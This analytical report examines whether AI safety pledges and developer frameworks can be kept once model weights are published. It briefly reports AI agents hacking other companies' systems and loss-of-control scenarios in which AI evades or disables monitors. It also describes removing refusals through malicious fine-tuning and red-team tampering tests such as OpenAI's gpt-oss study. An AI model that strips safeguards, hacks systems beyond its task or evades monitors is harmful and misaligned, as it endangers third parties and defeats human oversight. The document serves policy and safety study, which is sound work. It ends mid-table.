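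Once the weights are public, paragraph IV has much less effect. It can still stop the developer from building a more dangerous successor. It arguably also requires the developer to take down its download page, but it does not require the developer to recover copies.

### Further mitigations under Seoul V

Paragraph V is mostly about effort, and a developer that publishes its weights can still "continually invest" in better risk assessment. But this investment should include processes to "identify additional mitigations as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". By agreeing to "ensure" this, developers promise a result, and for a published model that result depends on copies they don't control.

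A developer might publish a model because it estimates that refusal training keeps the risk of cyberattacks below its threshold. If someone posts a cheap way to remove the refusals six months later, the developer can train and publish a more resistant version. Many users will switch to it, but the attackers who pushed the risk above the threshold will keep the old one.

The mitigations a developer identifies have to be ones that keep the risk down, and a safeguard that never reaches attackers' copies of the model doesn't do that. A signatory might argue that the verb "identify" only requires it to list suitable mitigations, even if nobody can apply them. The sentence also uses "should", which is weaker than the "will" that introduces the numbered paragraphs. But reading "identify" this way would also let a developer that hosts its own model identify a fix and never install it, which the drafters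 can hardly have meant.

A better defence is that mitigations can include measures outside the model. The developer could help software companies repair the vulnerabilities its model can exploit, or pay for better security at hospitals and utilities. This could reduce the risk substantially, and a redrafted clause might well include it. But it depends on other people acting in time, so the developer can't ensure it will be enough.

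Even with such help, the verdict for downloaded copies is "cannot be kept" rather than the weaker-form verdict. The developer has already declared any risk above the threshold intolerable, so a step that reduces the risk but leaves it above the threshold doesn't achieve the purpose of paragraph V. The verdict would be different for the developer's own service, or for a third-party host with a contract to install updates.

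Paragraph VI has the same problem, because signatories promise there to adhere to paragraphs I to V. Under paragraph VII, a company that has published a model's weights can at least state in its implementation report that it cannot add safeguards to existing copies. This wouldn't fulfil paragraph V, but governments would know which part of the pledge not to rely on.

### Rollback and usage limits

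Neither text has an express clause on usage limits or on rollback, meaning the replacement of a faulty model version with an earlier one for all its users. Signatories did not explicitly promise to withdraw a released model, ban abusive users or cap what anyone can do with the model. The White House clause closest to a usage limit is commitment 6, which commits companies to reporting which uses are appropriate and inappropriate, but not to preventing the inappropriate ones.

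Paragraphs II, III and V of the Seoul commitments only imply a duty to roll back a model, restrict who has access or block certain requests. If a developer retests a released model under paragraph II and finds that it breaches a risk threshold, paragraph V calls for further mitigations, and paragraph III gives "modifying system behaviours" as an example. For a hosted model, any of those three steps could meet the duty. The developer chooses which mitigation to use, so the pledge requires a rollback only if nothing else would bring the risk below the threshold. Explicit promises to take these steps appear mainly in companies' own frameworks.

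### How far the scope words exclude open releases

The July White House text covers models "more powerful than any currently released models". It makes more sense to check a model against this scope just before its release and treat it as covered from then on than to apply the wording literally. Read literally, the text excludes every model once it is released, because a model can't be more powerful than itself. Commitments 4 and 5 would then be pointless, since they deal with flaws that remain after testing and with content from "publicly available systems".

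The ambiguity over whether "current" means the date of signing or of each release changes the result for most open-weight models.

| Open-weight model | Scope wording | Compared with models at signing | Compared with models at its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | White House, July | Covered | Not covered, since OpenAI already had stronger hosted models |
| Meta's Muse Spark, open-weight version | White House, July | Covered | Not covered, since rivals had stronger models by then |
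| Cohere's Command A | White House, September | Almost certainly covered | Covered if it beat Cohere's earlier models |
| IBM's Granite 8B (2026) | White House, September | Probably covered | Covered only if it beat IBM's larger models |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Seoul | Covered | Not covered on a strict reading, since it trailed the best models by months |

The September version compares a model with the company's own best model, which works well for companies that publish their flagships. It wouldn't cover the weaker open models of a company that keeps its strongest models hosted. OpenAI and Google do this, but they signed the July version.

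The White House scope limit applies only "where commitments mention particular models". Commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 do, using phrases such as "models within scope". Commitments 2 and 7 and most of commitment 8 are general duties of the company. If an open-weight model falls outside the scope, its developer does not have to test it, report on it or reward people who find its flaws. The developer still has to work toward sharing information and carry out research on societal risks. The exclusion therefore removes the duties that would do most to make a release safer, even though an open releaser could easily keep most of them.

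In the Seoul text, "model" always means a frontier model, so none of the paragraphs apply to a model outside that definition. The definition is slightly broader than the White House one in another way, because a model only has to "match" the most advanced models, not beat them. It also uses the plural "models", which could mean a leading group and not just the single best model. GLM-5.2 might belong to such a group even though it trailed the leader.

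The list of signatories supports the broader reading. Companies such as Samsung, IBM and the Technology Innovation Institute did not have the world's most capable models in May 2024, so on the strict reading they signed a pledge that applied to none of their existing models. They may have signed with future models in mind, but it seems more likely that everyone expected the pledge to cover each company's leading models. The strict reading is also hard to apply, because a developer can't tell whether a new model matches the frontier until it has tested it. It therefore has to do at least some of the assessment before it can claim to be exempt.

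Auditors should state which reading they used and give the result under the other one if it differs. They also shouldn't let a company claim that a model falls outside a pledge and then count that model as evidence of keeping the pledge.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Mistral and Z.ai, whose main models are open-weight, did not sign either.

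Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quote enough of the wording to sort the duties.

| Part of the Accord | Duty | Verdict for downloaded copies | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training | Can be kept | The developer still has the only copy |
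| Internal controls | Monitor them during deployment | Can be kept in a weaker form | The developer can retest its own copy but can't watch the others |
| Internal controls | Ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Weaker form or cannot be kept | The verdict depends on what "unintended" means |
| Internal team | Ensure that controls, monitoring and detection work | Can be kept | It concerns the company's own controls |
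| Internal team and board committee | Ensure that issues are remediated | Can be kept in a weaker form | The developer can correct its own version but not the copies |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Can be kept | It concerns the company's own controls |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports | Can be kept | It concerns the company's own organisation |
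| Joint meetings | Establish standards and best practices | Can be kept | It requires only information and effort |

The duties to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee apply to the company, so it can meet them however it distributes its models. But all three exist to check the internal controls, which apply to the models "during training and deployment". After an open release, few deployment controls are left to check. The auditor has to assess whether monitoring operates "as intended", so a company that never intended to monitor downloaded copies could pass without serving the audit's purpose. A useful audit report would list which copies the controls cover and which they don't.

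In the promise about hacking, "unintended" might mean unintended by the user, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's system while doing an ordinary task. The signatories probably had this meaning in mind, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked other companies. An open releaser can train and test its model to avoid such behaviour before publication, which serves the promise's purpose for users who leave the safeguards in place. If "unintended" means unintended by the developer, the promise also covers criminals who deliberately use a downloaded copy to attack someone, and an open releaser can't keep it.

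"Issues" is just as unclear. The company can repair faults in its own controls, but if "issues" also covers faults in the model, remediation has the same limits as repairs under White House commitment 4.

The Accord refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", but its four layers define neither "frontier" nor "deployment". Law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) observes that few companies train such models while many more deploy them, and that it is unclear whether deployers will adopt the Accord. Their adoption matters for open-weight models because third-party hosts could monitor users where the developer can't. If "training and deploying" means companies that do both, the Accord doesn't cover a firm that only hosts other developers' models. If it means companies that do either, the Accord covers hosts, but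 they haven't signed it.

None of the four layers requires a company to withhold a dangerous model. Under Seoul IV, a developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it publishes the weights, when it has the most control. The Accord places more emphasis on monitoring and remediation, much of which becomes impossible after publication. Meta published Muse Spark's weights sixteen days after signing. Nothing in the four layers prevented this, but Meta could no longer perform some of the deployment duties they impose for downloaded copies.

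More detailed standards could resolve some of these ambiguities. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves standards to regular meetings between the companies. Those meetings carry antitrust risk. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

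## What the developers' own safety frameworks promise

Developers' own safety frameworks are more specific than the White House and Seoul texts. They typically name the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release, the safeguards it would then need, and what the company will do if it can't provide them. A developer that publishes a model's weights can still keep most promises about testing the model and withholding it, but promises about safeguarding it in use are harder to keep, because most companies wrote them for models they host.

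### Elements that assume a hosted model

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. At least nine of those companies have published the weights of some of their models: Amazon, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral, Z.ai, IBM and the Technology Innovation Institute were not on the list, so an auditor working from it could test Mistral only against the Seoul text.

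METR sorts the frameworks' contents into nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Does it assume a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | No |
| Security of the weights | 11 | It assumes the weights are secret, so it ends at publication |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | Mostly yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Not before release, but yes afterwards |
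| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | No, since the developer can retest its own copy |
| Accountability | 12 | No |
| Updating the policy | 12 | No |

All twelve frameworks include deployment mitigations, the commitments that depend most on the developer hosting the model. METR notes that these mitigations work only while the developer holds the weights securely. This is accurate for the filters, account checks and monitoring that make up much of the companies' lists. It is slightly too strong as a general claim, because a downloaded model keeps its refusal training until someone removes it and lacks any dangerous knowledge the developer kept out of its training data.

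A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can promise to withdraw it. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if the company couldn't provide the safeguards a model needed, even as a stopgap, it would "de-deploy the model" and substitute a less capable one. A developer that publishes a model's weights couldn't keep this promise for copies already downloaded. Microsoft promised abuse monitoring "in line with Microsoft's Product Terms", but complying with this clause would have no practical effect for a model it offered only as a download.

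Some promises that a developer can fulfill before release also have little value for an open model. xAI promised to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A developer that publishes its model's weights could run that test and report the result truthfully, but the test measures refusals, and users can train the model to stop refusing. Auditors should therefore check whether a company tests its models with the safeguards on or off.

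Publishing the weights is the last step that a developer releasing an open model controls, so its conditions for halting deployment matter more than those of a developer that hosts its model. METR found no such conditions in the frameworks of Cohere, Magic and Nvidia, and no capability thresholds in Cohere's or Nvidia's. Cohere and Nvidia both publish weights, so their frameworks lack the two elements that would be most useful for their open models. METR notes that these two frameworks focus on risks in particular fields of use and not only on catastrophes.

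METR quotes two legal texts that fit open releases better than many of the companies' own frameworks do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", so the requirement doesn't cover published ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A developer that publishes weights can't meet this standard with a filter on its own servers.

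### Meta's two frameworks

Meta treats open release as one of several ways to deploy a model. In its *Frontier AI Framework 1.1*, Meta (2025) used three thresholds to sort models by how much they would help someone carry out a "threat scenario", such as a small group with modest skills completing complex laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the thresholds but changes their consequences.

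| Threshold | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop only if catastrophic risks are acceptable, and deploy only with mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate |
| High | Do not release | Deploy only with mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |

Replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" is less of a retreat than it seems, because the older framework also required staff to reduce a high risk to moderate and allowed the release of moderate models. The new framework is stricter about some thresholds. A model now reaches the high threshold if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Before, it had to provide "significant uplift", and the critical threshold applied only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Meta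 also made one of its cyber scenarios easier to meet by changing it from breaking into a fully patched corporate network with the best available protection to breaking into a network whose security is typical of its kind.

For an open release, the main issue is which mitigations Meta may count. The 2025 framework's examples were fine-tuning, misuse filtering, sanctions screening, blocking by country and staged release. Of these, only fine-tuning changes the weights. Meta could block its download page in certain countries, but people there could get the model from someone else.

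The new framework requires Meta to validate that mitigations reduce the risk to a level "commensurate for its deployment mechanism". A filter on Meta's servers therefore shouldn't count in favour of publishing the weights. Applied strictly, the framework would let Meta publish only models that are at the moderate threshold without any safeguards, until safeguards inside the weights can withstand determined tampering. Meta could keep that promise in full, because it doesn't depend on what happens after the weights are downloaded.

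Neither framework commits Meta to watching how people use downloaded copies. In 2025, Meta candidly listed better ways to monitor open models after release as a subject for further research. Meta can easily follow through on this because it requires only effort.

The new framework adds reporting duties that a developer can meet when it releases weights openly. Meta promises a "preparedness report" for each closed or open release of a frontier model, covering its risk assessment, test results, mitigations and reasons for deploying. It also promises to update the report promptly if the model is involved in a major incident or moves from closed deployment to open release. Muse Spark made that move in 2026, so an auditor could check whether Meta updated its report.

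Another clause applies to minor modifications that make a frontier model more capable in a dangerous field. The modified model should "remain subject to at least equivalent mitigations". Meta can ensure this for its own modifications. If the clause also covers derivatives made by others, Meta can't keep it, because whoever makes a derivative decides which safeguards to leave in.

The new framework also adds loss of control to the cyber, chemical and biological risks that Meta already covered. Meta defines it as humans losing the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems with significant real-world impact. One outcome it wants to prevent is losing the ability to monitor an AI system in operation. Its scenarios involve AI that evades or disables its monitors, but Meta also gives up the ability to monitor a model's copies when people download the weights. Whoever runs a copy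 can still monitor it and shut it down. If Meta relied on monitoring to make such a model safe, it would therefore depend on people it may not know.

The 2025 framework was inconsistent about its scope. Its introduction copied the Seoul wording, which covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while its glossary covered only models that exceed them. Meta has since applied its framework more widely. According to Verdict, Meta says it evaluated Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop, under the new framework and assessed it for open-weight release. The stakes are higher for larger models, and Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes* (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

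### One deployment rule for hosted and open models

OpenAI's central promise uses "deploy" for both hosted and published models. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, OpenAI says it does not deploy models that reach its High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

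For gpt-oss, OpenAI applied the thresholds to versions it had fine-tuned for biological and cyber misuse, which makes the promise suitable for an open release. If even the altered model stays below High, the framework doesn't require the safeguards that OpenAI would lose by publishing the weights. If it reaches High, the framework requires "robust and effective safeguards" and controls on who can access the weights. Publishing the weights would remove those controls, so a strict reading rules out open release at High.

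OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept "any residual risks", so that reading may not prevail. An auditor should ask who accepted the risk of an open release and whether they assumed the safeguards would stay in place.

Google DeepMind's framework explicitly treats open release as an exception. It recommends a level of security for the weights of any model that reaches a "critical capability level", at which the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. But Google can also consider the model acceptable if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google can always keep this promise because it weighs the benefits and risks itself. The framework gives this condition as an example, alongside one about deployment mitigations, and doesn't make clear whether a model must meet both. An auditor could reasonably ask for both,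 since otherwise large benefits could justify publishing a model whose risk Google hasn't reduced to an appropriate level.

After deployment, Google may update its mitigations so that the remaining risk stays acceptable. For Gemma, its family of open-weight models, Google can do this only in a weaker form, by publishing a corrected version.

Amazon's framework has a stricter condition for release. Amazon won't deploy a model that crosses one of its critical thresholds unless safeguards adequately reduce the risk, for example by "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". If Ergo had crossed a threshold, Amazon would have had to show that people with the weights couldn't reliably restore the capability. Amazon also lists training models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers, but it can provide only a weaker form of this safeguard for an open model.

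Nvidia says that if a model shows frontier capabilities, the company will "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel". The word "initially" leaves it free to publish the weights later. Nvidia also says it will restrict fine-tuning without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its own fine-tuning tool. It can keep that promise after publishing a model's weights, because the clause covers only its own software. Someone who wants to remove the refusals from a downloaded copy can use a different tool, so the clause does almost nothing to stop them.

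### A framework written for open weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), by Concordia AI and Z.ai, is a companion to a more general framework that Concordia AI produced with Shanghai AI Lab. Both follow the same six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, mitigating them and governing the process.

The framework covers only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous fields, to avoid burdening smaller projects. It addresses misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes that risk worse.

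For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people deploy it. Concordia AI and Z.ai say that all three depend on controlling the interface between users and the model, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights. The replacements they propose provide part of the same protection.

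| Control lost | Replacement | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking users' identities | Download platforms and hosts do the checking | Use restrictions often disappear when people upload derivatives |
| Filtering prompts and answers | The developer publishes a separate filter with the weights | Anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out |
| Overseeing deployment | The developer watches public derivatives and misuse of similar hosted models | Private use stays hidden |

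Under the test for pledge clauses, each replacement is a weaker form of the original duty. The filter still helps honest users avoid accidents and may deter unskilled attackers. Because these measures are limited, the framework relies more on steps taken before release, such as removing hazardous material from the training data. It describes this as one of the most durable defences available, though a model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt.

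The framework sets a risk threshold by combining four factors: the settings in which people may deploy the model, the people who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh the fourth. The framework also calls for lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Considering the factors together is sensible, because a model that finds software vulnerabilities is less dangerous if most companies repair theirs quickly. But the framework relies on a single overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, so two assessors with the same evidence could disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

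The result of the assessment places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is acceptable, including from modified versions | Publishes the weights in full |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

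The green zone's condition suits an open release because it also covers versions of the model whose safeguards someone has removed. A developer that meets the condition doesn't need to control the copies later.

In the yellow zone, the developer can give vetted researchers access, approve individual downloads, or host the model while it considers publishing the weights. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's example. These options give the developer or a platform some control, but only until the weights are freely available. If a model's risk is tolerable only because a platform checks everyone who downloads it, that check gives no protection against a copy that an approved user posts elsewhere. A careful developer would therefore wait until the model meets the green zone's condition before publishing the weights without restrictions.

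A model can also move into the red zone after release, for example if researchers find a new way to draw out its abilities. The framework acknowledges that the developer can't reverse the release and that mitigation must then shift to the wider ecosystem. This is more realistic than a promise to withdraw the model, but it leaves much of the work to people who didn't decide to publish it. The framework also notes that it is still unsettled who bears responsibility when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes.

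The framework also makes two recommendations that would suit the pledge of any developer that publishes its models' weights. A developer should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the way it releases the model. It should also review a series of releases together, because small increases in risk can add up even if each release seems acceptable.

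As a Seoul signatory, Z.ai agreed to publish its own safety framework. Whether this document meets that promise is debatable. It discusses thresholds, mitigations and grounds for suspending a release, as the Seoul text requires, but it consists of recommendations to developers in general, with verbs such as "should" and "recommend". If Z.ai published a model in the red zone, an auditor could say that it had ignored its own advice, but not that it had broken a promise unless Z.ai had also stated that it would follow the framework.

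### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, which signed neither set of pledges, published a summary of its policy on systemic risks on 3 December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assesses open-weight release separately from its website and API, because the safeguards on its servers don't come with the weights.

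In each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and puts it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier | Analyse the risk against "red lines", apply strict mitigations and get approval |
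| L3 | Matches or exceeds frontier models | Show a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and record it internally |

IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* adds that DeepSeek will consider a staged release for L2 models. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. DeepSeek can carry out all these steps because they come before the weights are public.

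The tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek trains a model slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight rival. The model falls into L2 and needs approval. If Moonshot then publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's moves down to L1, although it is as dangerous as before. Similarly, an L3 model could drop to L2 within months as closed models improve.

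This approach makes some sense, because withholding DeepSeek's model protects few people if attackers can already download something stronger. But if companies each compare their models with the latest open release, together they could raise the risk in small steps, a cumulative effect that Concordia AI and Z.ai warn about. DeepSeek's red lines should limit this, because they concern the risk itself, not how a model ranks against others. They would limit it more if DeepSeek also required the red-line analysis for L1 models.

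News reports differ on whether DeepSeek tests L1 models without its server-side safeguards. 刘 writes that DeepSeek runs this test on every model it plans to publish, while IT之家 lists it as a condition for L2. If L1 models were exempt, DeepSeek could approve one by relying on filters that downloaders won't have.

Outsiders will find it hard to check the L3 promise, because DeepSeek has to show that a safety margin exists but keeps the record inside the company. An ethics committee must approve the publication of weights at L2 and above. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that the committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but people whose products depend on a release will help decide whether the margin is large enough.

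程 reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of V4 Pro independently, and that Concordia AI published the results in November 2026. DeepSeek also promises to release every general-purpose model with a model card, a public summary of the model's properties and tests. An auditor could ask DeepSeek to state in the card which tier the model was in and how large the margin was.

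### Verdicts on the frameworks

The table sorts the main promises for a model whose weights the developer has published or plans to publish.

| Framework | Promise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Do not release models at the high threshold | Can be kept | It binds the decision to publish |
| Meta, new framework | Reduce the risk to moderate before deployment | Can be kept | Meta can withhold the model |
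| Meta, new framework | Publish and update preparedness reports | Can be kept | It requires only information |
| Meta, new framework | Keep equivalent mitigations on modified models | Cannot be kept for other people's derivatives | Whoever modifies the model chooses its safeguards |
| OpenAI | Do not deploy a High model until its risks are sufficiently minimised | Can be kept | OpenAI can withhold the model |
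| OpenAI | Control access to the weights of a High model | Cannot be kept after publication | Anyone can download them |
| Google | Update mitigations after deployment | Can be kept in a weaker form | A new version doesn't replace existing copies |
| Amazon | Train models to resist malicious fine-tuning | Can be kept in a weaker form | Enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards |
| Microsoft | Monitor for abuse under its product terms | Empty compliance for a model offered only as a download | Microsoft has no service to monitor |
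| Nvidia | Restrict fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer | Can be kept | It covers only Nvidia's own tool |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Suspend release in the red zone | Can be kept before publication | It binds the decision to publish, if Z.ai adopts it as a promise |
| DeepSeek | Publish L3 models only with a recorded safety margin | Can be kept | It binds the decision to publish, though outsiders can't see the record |

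## Testing a model before its weights are published

Any developer can test a model before publishing its weights, but proper testing takes more work for an open release than for a hosted model. A company that hosts its model can test the product it sells, with the refusal training and filters in place. A developer that publishes the weights also has to test what other people could turn the model into. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends measuring the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights through fine-tuning.

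*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users will never try to remove a model's safeguards, but a few highly motivated attackers are enough to cause concern. The report says attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a danger that testing only the open model wouldn't reveal.

### Steps in a pre-release test

A thorough test has five steps:

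1. Test the model as trained, which shows what ordinary users will get.
2. Test it after simulated tampering. The developer acts as the attacker, training copies of the model to stop refusing and to get better at dangerous tasks.
3. Compare the tampered copies with models that people can already use, to estimate how much risk the release would add.
4. Set a safety margin, so that a result just below the risk threshold doesn't count as a pass.
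5. Choose the release channel, such as hosted access, access for vetted users or published weights.

Developers often skip simulated tampering. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models didn't mention it. Some developers reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts, as Google did for its first Gemma models and Meta did for Llama 3, but those refusal rates apply only to the version they released.

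The safety margin allows for errors in the other steps. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for one especially when a developer intends to publish the weights, because virtually all safeguards are currently unreliable. It also suggests running a larger test when a result is too uncertain to treat the model as safe to publish. For example, if a developer's threshold is a score of 50% on some dangerous task and its model scores 45%, give or take 8 points, the true score could be above 50%.

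### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI followed most of these steps before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but couldn't train a similar model from scratch. They didn't do the same for AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

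The researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answering harmful requests. This brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. They also trained the biology version on specialist data and taught it to search the web. They trained the cyber version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text.

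They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its High threshold in both areas.

| Tests | Result for the tampered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point above o3 on one test and below it on the other three |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
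| Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | Below o3, and no clear improvement on the original gpt-oss |
| Five simulated networks to attack | 0% without hints, the same as every other model tested |

Testing only the released version isn't enough, as one of the biology tests shows. Human experts score about 20% on its long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the tampered version scored higher than the experts. But even the tampered version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

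OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how OpenAI used these results to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods hadn't achieved this. OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and decided it wouldn't, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Neither answer relied on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests, which makes the study a good example for other developers who publish weights.

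OpenAI also had METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a test based on laboratory procedures that weren't available online.

The study could have erred in either direction. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. But they may have underestimated its full abilities, because they used fairly little training data and simple tools. Their cyber data included no real attacks on previously unknown flaws. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Making that many attempts against a live system would be risky, but an attacker looking for flaws in open-source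 code could make them unnoticed.

Small differences in the scores mean little. The researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and the one-point lead over o3 disappeared when OpenAI tested the final version for the model card.

### Tampering tests of later models

Among models released up to 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab has since reported one for its Inkling and Inkling-Small models. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and found that these versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models. It acknowledges that neither model is at the frontier, so they aren't counterexamples to what Casper and colleagues wrote.

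The evidence for four better-known releases of 2026 doesn't provide one either.

| Model | Reported testing | Does it show that the developer tested a tampered version? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI tested its cyber capabilities before Moonshot published the weights | No, since governments ran these tests |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's vetted partners evaluated it, and its model card gives capability scores | No, and the card has no tampering results |
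| Muse Glimmer | Meta says it assessed the model for open-weight release under its framework | No, since that assessment needn't include tampering |
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI compared V4 Pro with US models, and Concordia AI assessed a version of it | No, since outside organisations did this work |

The companies may have run tests they didn't publish. An auditor should ask each company whether it fine-tuned its model for harmful tasks, how much it spent on this and what it found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that such tests are still uncommon and that researchers don't yet know how to rigorously estimate a tampered model's worst behaviour.

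Outsiders can find some of a model's dangerous abilities before its weights are public, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. According to the two agencies, Moonshot launched the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so they had at most eleven days to test it first. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, so the agencies could see these abilities without removing any refusals. But they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and an attacker might get more out of K3 by training it further.

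### The case for lower thresholds

Even with a perfect test, the developer still has to decide how much capability is too much. The four factors in Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework help explain why it sets this limit lower for open-weight models.

Publishing the weights worsens two of the framework's four factors. The developer can no longer block harmful requests (deployment environment), and every kind of attacker gets the model at once (threat source). According to the framework, unskilled users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, since a professional team can do it once and share the result. The other two factors are what the model can do after tampering (enabling capability) and how much harm society can withstand (societal resilience).

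This example uses invented figures to compare a hosted and an open-weight version of the same model, on the assumption that society can withstand ten serious cyberattacks a year.

| | Hosted | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to use the model for an attack each year (threat source) | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of them that the developer blocks (deployment environment) | 90% | 0% |
| People who still have its help | 50 | 1,000 |
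| Attacks that society can withstand each year (societal resilience) | 10 | 10 |
| Highest acceptable success rate per person (enabling capability) | 20% | 1% |

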